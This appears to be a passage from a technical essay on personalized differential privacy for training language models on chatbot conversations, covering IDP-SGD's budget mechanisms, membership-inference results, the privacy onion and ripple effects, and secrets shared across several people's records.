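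One way to meet this definition is to drop every sensitive record and keep each harmless one with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−ε</sup>, so a missing record could be either sensitive or harmless. This keeps only 39% of the harmless records at ε = 0.5 and 63% at ε = 1. A developer could train on the kept records without adding noise, but those records would have no protection.

Doudalis and colleagues tried this on records of devices moving among 64 Wi-Fi access points in a university building. Classifiers trained on the released records were nearly as accurate as non-private ones, while a DP classifier did little better than one with no access to the data. A language model developer could more easily do without 61% of a very large collection of web pages than 61% of its harmless conversations.

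The guarantee also covers one record at a time and assumes the attacker knows of no link between records. If a user's 20 conversations were all harmless, the chance of dropping all of them at ε = 0.5 would be *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.005%. An attacker who found them all missing could be fairly sure that some were sensitive.

### Whether IDP-SGD meets the new definition

Nobody appears to have published an answer for IDP-SGD, but its algorithms suggest one. Boenisch and colleagues prove their guarantee by comparing training runs with and without a record, using the same noise multiplier, sampling rates and clipping norms in both. If those settings are fixed in advance, the proof seems to meet the requirements of add-remove heterogeneous DP, except that its guarantee has a nonzero δ. Chaudhuri and Courtade define add-remove heterogeneous DP only for δ = 0 and leave a version with δ to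 future work.

However, IDP-SGD calculates its settings from the sizes of the budget groups. Removing the woman's conversation makes the medical group smaller, which can change the settings for everybody, and the proof doesn't account for this.

For example, suppose a developer uses Scale to fine-tune a model on 10,000 conversations. A thousand are medical and need a noise multiplier of 3, while the rest need 1. If the other inputs stay the same, the shared multiplier is 1.07143 with the woman's conversation and 1.07136 without it. If the developer published the multiplier to five decimal places, an attacker who knew the other records could work out whether hers was included.

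Even if the developer keeps the multiplier secret, the noise could reveal the difference of 0.0064%. In a model with a billion parameters, the gradients of 10,000 conversations can point in at most 10,000 independent directions. Everything in the remaining directions is noise, so an attacker who sees one complete update and knows the gradients could measure the noise level to within about 0.002%. With a hundred updates, the attacker could detect the difference with little doubt.

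That attacker is very powerful, but the standard accounting for DP-SGD allows for an attacker who sees every update. Someone with only the finished model would find the difference much harder to detect. The difference also shrinks as the training set grows. With ten million conversations, even an attacker who saw 100,000 updates would barely detect it.

Ordinary DP-SGD has a milder version of this problem, since developers usually calculate its settings from the total number of records, which they treat as public. Treating the size of each budget group as public would be riskier. If an attacker knew that the training set had 1,000 medical conversations and could account for 999 of them, they could infer that the last belonged to the one person whose conversation they hadn't seen.

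Ding, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Hybrid-PDP*, treat even the smallest budget in a dataset as private. Their method answers database queries rather than training models. To choose a threshold, it counts the records that each of several candidates would keep, and adds noise to the counts before comparing them. This choice uses half of each record's budget.

A similar repair should work for IDP-SGD and sacrifice less. The developer could use 0.05 of every record's budget for a noisy count of each group, which would typically be off by about 20 records, and calculate the settings from those counts. Errors in the counts would make the average batch size or clipping norm slightly wrong, but each record would still have the protection its budget requires. The bound on telling a medical conversation from a harmless one would remain 8.5.

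### Keeping the budgets secret

Boenisch and colleagues recognize that budgets can reveal sensitive information. In a medical dataset, for example, people with cancer might choose stricter budgets to hide their diagnosis. They argue that only the model's trainer needs to know the budgets, and the trainer already has the data. Everyone else sees only the finished model, and they cite theoretical work showing that nobody can efficiently determine a model's privacy guarantee just by querying it.

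They also argue that their own membership inference attack would not reveal one person's budget. The attack needed more than 1,500 trained models to show that records with ε = 10 and ε = 20 differed in average risk, and the two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify a single record reliably. They concede that budgets as far apart as 0.1 and 100 would be easier to distinguish, but expect developers to avoid such gaps because they make the model worse.

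This is a reasonable argument about current attacks, but not a guarantee. It also applies better to budgets that people choose than to budgets computed from content. If the developer announces that medical conversations have ε = 0.5, anyone can work out the budget of a given text by reading it. Which text the woman wrote is still secret, but her conversation's budget is a clue to it.

Ding and colleagues suggest hiding a record's budget among decoys. For each record, the developer publishes one imaginary copy for every possible budget, perhaps a thousand copies, and keeps secret which copy is in the dataset. But their definition protects each copy only up to its own budget. By the same reasoning as before, the bound on telling a copy with a budget of 0.5 from one with a budget of 8 is still the sum of the two budgets, 8.5.

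Alaggan and colleagues instead made the groups overlap by drawing each person's budget at random. People who were very concerned about privacy received 0, 0.5 or 1 times the maximum budget, while unconcerned people always received the maximum, so someone with the maximum budget might belong to either group. But a third of the most concerned people would then get the weakest protection, which is a serious drawback for a scheme meant to hide their concern about privacy.

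Paying people for their data raises the same difficulty, since someone with a disease to hide may ask for more money. According to Chaudhuri and Courtade, Ghosh and Roth showed in 2011 that no meaningful auction for data can make honesty every seller's best strategy while protecting both the data and how much each seller values privacy. Chaudhuri and Courtade point out that the result also relies on the usual definition of personalized DP, which they consider unsuitable when data and budgets are correlated.

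## Whether one person's protection depends on other people's budgets

According to *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, a person's actual risk under Sample, the version of IDP-SGD that gives each budget its own sampling rate, depends on everyone else's budgets as well as their own. A chatbot user who chooses a budget of ε = 8 still gets the guarantee at ε = 8, but probably won't realize that other people's choices also affect the risk.

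### One pair of numbers is one point on a curve

For every ε, a training procedure has a smallest δ at which the privacy guarantee holds, and these (ε, δ) pairs form its privacy curve. Developers usually report a single pair, but two procedures that share that pair can have different values of δ at every other ε.

For example, suppose training has only one step. One procedure uses every record, with a noise multiplier of 0.91. Another uses each record with a probability of 5%, with a noise multiplier of 0.65. Both satisfy DP at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹², but the rest of their curves look like this:

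| ε | δ if the step uses every record | δ if it samples 5% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The δ at ε = 0 is the attacker's advantage, the largest possible gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in membership inference. An attacker who starts at even odds could guess right 71% of the time against the first procedure and 51% against the second, because the second usually leaves the record out when it samples. Above ε = 8, the second procedure has the larger δ. It adds less noise when it does use the record, so very large privacy losses are more likely than under the first, though still extremely rare.

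In *Beyond the Calibration Point*, Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) measured how much such differences matter for DP-SGD. They raised the sampling rate from 1% to between 4% and 90%, adjusting the noise to keep ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker's lowest possible error rate fell by up to 12 percentage points. In a similar comparison at ε = 4, the limit on how often an attacker could reconstruct a training record rose by about 15%.

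### How other people's choices change the curve

Sample uses the same noise for everybody and keeps the average batch size fixed. If many users choose strict budgets, the algorithm draws their records less often and other users' records more often to fill its batches. It must then add more noise to keep those other records within their budgets. The treatment of a user with ε = 8 therefore moves closer to the first procedure in the table, with more frequent sampling and more noise.

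*Your Privacy Depends on Others* calculates the size of this effect for 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes through the data. It fixes one group's budget at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹², then varies the size and budget of a second group. The attacker's advantage against the first group ranges from 0.15 to 0.4, so an attacker starting from even odds would guess correctly between 57.5% and 70% of the time. Both figures are far below the 99.97% that ε = 8 alone would allow, so no one's guarantee fails.

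The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to one sentence in its results, the risk rises as more records get loose budgets. But the discussion of the calculated advantages, the caption of the results table and the design of the attacks all indicate that the risk rises as more records get strict budgets. The one-step example also supports this, so the sentence in the results is probably a mistake.

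In a mixed training set, the effect may therefore help the private conversations. If most records are web pages with loose budgets, Sample rarely draws the few strict conversations, which lowers an attacker's advantage against them. Users with loose budgets are worse off when most other budgets are strict, which could happen if a company fine-tunes only on conversations and most of its users ask for strong protection.

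Dropping the fixed batch size wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone would still share a noise multiplier calculated from all the budgets. If the developer based that multiplier on the smallest or largest budget, a single participant could change everybody's curve. The developer could instead choose the noise before seeing any budgets and derive each record's sampling rate from its own budget. The batch size would then vary with the mix of budgets, which might make training less efficient.

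### Testing the effect

The researchers looked for the effect with LiRA, using 512 comparison models for each setting. They trained small networks on nine datasets: two about borrowers, one of spoken letters, four of medical images, and the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photos. They randomly gave each record one of two budgets and repeated the assignment with five random seeds. The share of records with the stricter budget ranged from 20% to 80%.

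Each record's privacy score measures its exposure. The score is the difference between the model's average confidence with and without the record in training, divided by the spread of those confidences. As the share of strict budgets rose, scores rose for people with loose budgets as well as those with strict ones on every dataset except the full version of MNIST, where there was no significant trend. Accuracy also fell, from 73.5% to 57.2% on the spoken letters.

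A malicious developer could exploit this by giving everyone except a chosen target a much smaller budget than they allowed. Because a personal budget sets only a maximum, this would increase the target's risk without exceeding anyone's budget. Participants could also create this risk by agreeing to ask for strict budgets. If five hospitals trained a model together on equal amounts of data, four of them could control 80% of the budgets and expose the fifth hospital's patients.

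The experiment tested only the developer's version, on credit-card customers' records. The target always had ε = 32, and everyone else had 32, 16, 8 or 4. The experiment used 256,000 models, 64 for each combination of 1,000 targets and four budgets. The researchers count the attack as successful against 62% of the targets, and some privacy scores rose by as much as 0.5. If the confidences follow bell curves of equal width, a rise from 0 to 0.5 would increase the attacker's advantage from 0 to about 0.38.

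The 62% figure is less certain than the largest increases. With 64 models, half of them trained on the target, chance alone can shift a score by about 0.12, so some of the smaller increases may be noise. The attack also assumes control over every other record's budget, and the target's own budget already offers almost no formal protection. A group of users would find it much harder to do this to one person among millions.

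The choice of δ also made the effect easier to see. For 50,000 records, δ = 10⁻⁶ would already follow the usual advice, but the researchers used 10⁻¹² because the curves can then diverge more. They point out that VaultGemma's δ was about 10⁻¹⁰, so very small values occur in practice. When they compared two settings with roughly similar protection, the attacker's advantage varied by 0.16 at δ = 10⁻¹² and by 0.07 at δ = 10⁻³. They didn't test any language models, so the size of the effect on conversations is unknown.

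### Using Scale, or capping the extra risk

Scale, which varies the clipping norm instead of the sampling rate, avoids dependence on other people's budgets in theory. Those budgets change the noise and a record's clipping norm in the same proportion, so the record's privacy curve is the same as if everyone had that record's budget.

When the researchers repeated their tests with Scale, they still found a trend, but it was about ten times smaller. They think it arises because different clipping norms change what the model learns. In the experiments by Boenisch and colleagues, Scale was about as accurate as Sample, so a developer who switches to Scale should lose little accuracy.

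For developers who prefer Sample, *Your Privacy Depends on Others* proposes a contract with three numbers instead of two. Besides ε and δ, each user gets a cap on how far their risk may differ from what it would be in ordinary training with their budget for everyone. The cap uses a measure that Kaissis and colleagues developed for comparing whole privacy curves. Let π be the probability, in the attacker's view, that a record was in the training set before the attacker examines the model. Let *R*(π) be the attacker's lowest possible error rate against the actual training procedure, and *R*₀(π) the same against the ordinary one. The contract requires

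$$\max_{\pi}\;\left|R(\pi)-R_0(\pi)\right|\;\le\;\bar{\Delta}.$$

With a cap of 0.05, the error rate can differ by at most 5 percentage points, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. A cap on the attacker's advantage would be simpler but would cover only attackers who start at even odds.

In the earlier calculation, advantages of 0.15 and 0.4 correspond to error rates of 42.5% and 30%, which are 12.5 points apart. A cap of 0.05 would rule out at least one of these cases, because two error rates that are each within 5 points of the ordinary one can be at most 10 points apart. A developer who exceeded the cap could switch to Scale, or change the mix by adding public records with suitable budgets.

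A weakness of the contract is that ε and δ alone don't define "ordinary training". The developer also chooses the sampling rate, noise and number of steps, and could choose settings that are already risky. Kaissis and colleagues found the highest risk with high sampling rates and many steps, which developers often use to improve accuracy. Users would therefore need to know the risk of the ordinary procedure as well as the cap, and few would know how to interpret either. The paper that proposed the contract describes a practical defence as an open problem.

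### Removing some records can expose others

Other people's choices also matter when a developer leaves records out. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used LiRA to find the 5,000 CIFAR-10 photos (a tenth of the dataset) that were easiest to detect. They removed those photos and trained new models on the rest without DP.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally detected 1.5% of all the training photos but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that stayed. After the removal, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000. Removing the most exposed layer of photos had exposed another layer beneath it, hence the name.

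Carlini and colleagues ruled out three simple explanations. Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical rankings, so measurement noise was tiny. Removing 5,000 random photos made no difference, which showed that the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. They also filled the gap with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labeled photos, and the remaining CIFAR-10 photos were still more exposed than expected, so the effect didn't come from freed room in the model alone.

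The best explanation is that a photo is unusual only in comparison with others like it. For the ten photos whose exposure rose most, the full removal raised the attacker's advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing just the 25 most influential photos for each of them produced more than half of that increase.

This could be a problem for a developer who drops sensitive conversations and trains on the others without DP. If ten people discuss the same rare illness and a detector finds nine of them, the tenth person's conversation is the only one about that illness left in the training data. That person would then be more exposed than if the detector had found nobody. No one seems to have tested this with conversations, but there is evidence of a similar effect in language models.

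In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with email addresses inserted once each. They extracted as many addresses as they could with 25,000 prompts, removed those from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the attack. This extracted new addresses, and they needed four rounds of removal before the same prompts extracted no more. The new addresses had already been fairly easy for the first model to predict.

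Here even removing a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones, unlike in the photo experiment. Ordinary variation between training runs doesn't seem to explain this, because models retrained on the full data revealed fewer new addresses than models retrained after a removal.

Adding data can also expose people whose data was already in the training set. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing sets of email addresses. Adding addresses made up to about 7.5 times as many of the original ones extractable. In a separate experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When the researchers removed later passages containing similar names, only ten of these became extractable. An address such as john.mccarthy@gmail.com may therefore become extractable after the model trains on text that mentions more people called John.

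None of these models used DP. A record's DP guarantee holds whatever the other records are, so its privacy loss stays within its ε when other people add or withdraw their data, or when the model is later trained on other people's data. But the results of individual accounting or an audit may no longer hold if other users withdraw their data and the developer retrains the model.

### A secret under somebody else's budget

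A personal budget has a more basic limitation, which is that it covers a person's records rather than the facts about them. Suppose the woman sets her own budget to 1, while her sister keeps the default of 8 and tells the chatbot about the woman's diagnosis. Suppose also that the diagnosis is rare, so an attacker without the model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of guessing it. Ignoring δ, adding up the budgets gives these limits on the attacker's chance of success with the model:

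| The woman's conversation | The sister's conversation | Limit on guessing the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | ε = 1 | 0.07% |
| ε = 1 | ε = 8 | 81% |
| Left out | ε = 8 | 30% |

These are worst cases, and a real attack would probably do much worse. But the woman can't bring the limit below 30% by any choice she makes, while a uniform budget of 1 would keep it at 0.07%. Correct labels based on content would also help her, since they would put both conversations in the strict group.

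Making the user the privacy unit doesn't fix this either. Brown and colleagues found an email in the Enron corpus in which an employee sent his wife's Social Security number to a colleague to set up insurance. She didn't work at Enron and may not have written any of the messages in the corpus, so she would have no budget to set. Ideally the privacy unit would be the secret itself, but then someone would have to find every passage that refers to it.

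Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, offer a partial solution for messages. They attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients, and define neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in the text of every email involving one person. If Alice emails Bob that she hopes he is recovering from surgery, the guarantee for Bob covers her email as well as the emails he wrote. The algorithm selects emails before training so that nobody is involved in more than a fixed number of them, then adds enough noise to hide that many at once. Finding the largest such selection is computationally hard, but a simple method that adds emails one by one worked about as well as more elaborate ones in most of their tests.

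Their method uses one budget for everybody. With personal budgets, each email would presumably need the strictest budget of anyone involved. The method also requires knowing who is involved, which is easy for emails but not for chatbot conversations. The sister's conversation is linked only to one account, so a program would have to process the text to detect that it concerns the woman.

Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *IDP-Bench*, tested whether language models can recognise when information belongs to several people. They cite a real case in which a journalist pasted other people's WhatsApp messages into a chatbot to get help with an article. In 97 invented scenarios, such as shared photos and group chats, six of eight open models correctly identified the information as belonging to several people more than 90% of the time. These high scores are weak evidence that the models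 can recognise shared information, because the right answer was always yes. When asked which other people the information concerned, seven of the eight scored below 74%. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and current ones would probably do better.

Ganesh and colleagues assume that the list of people attached to each record stays the same when the record's text changes. A program that compiles the list by reading the text would violate this assumption, even if it made no mistakes. Replacing the woman's diagnosis with a recipe would also remove her name from the list, so the guarantee would have the same gap as a budget set by content.
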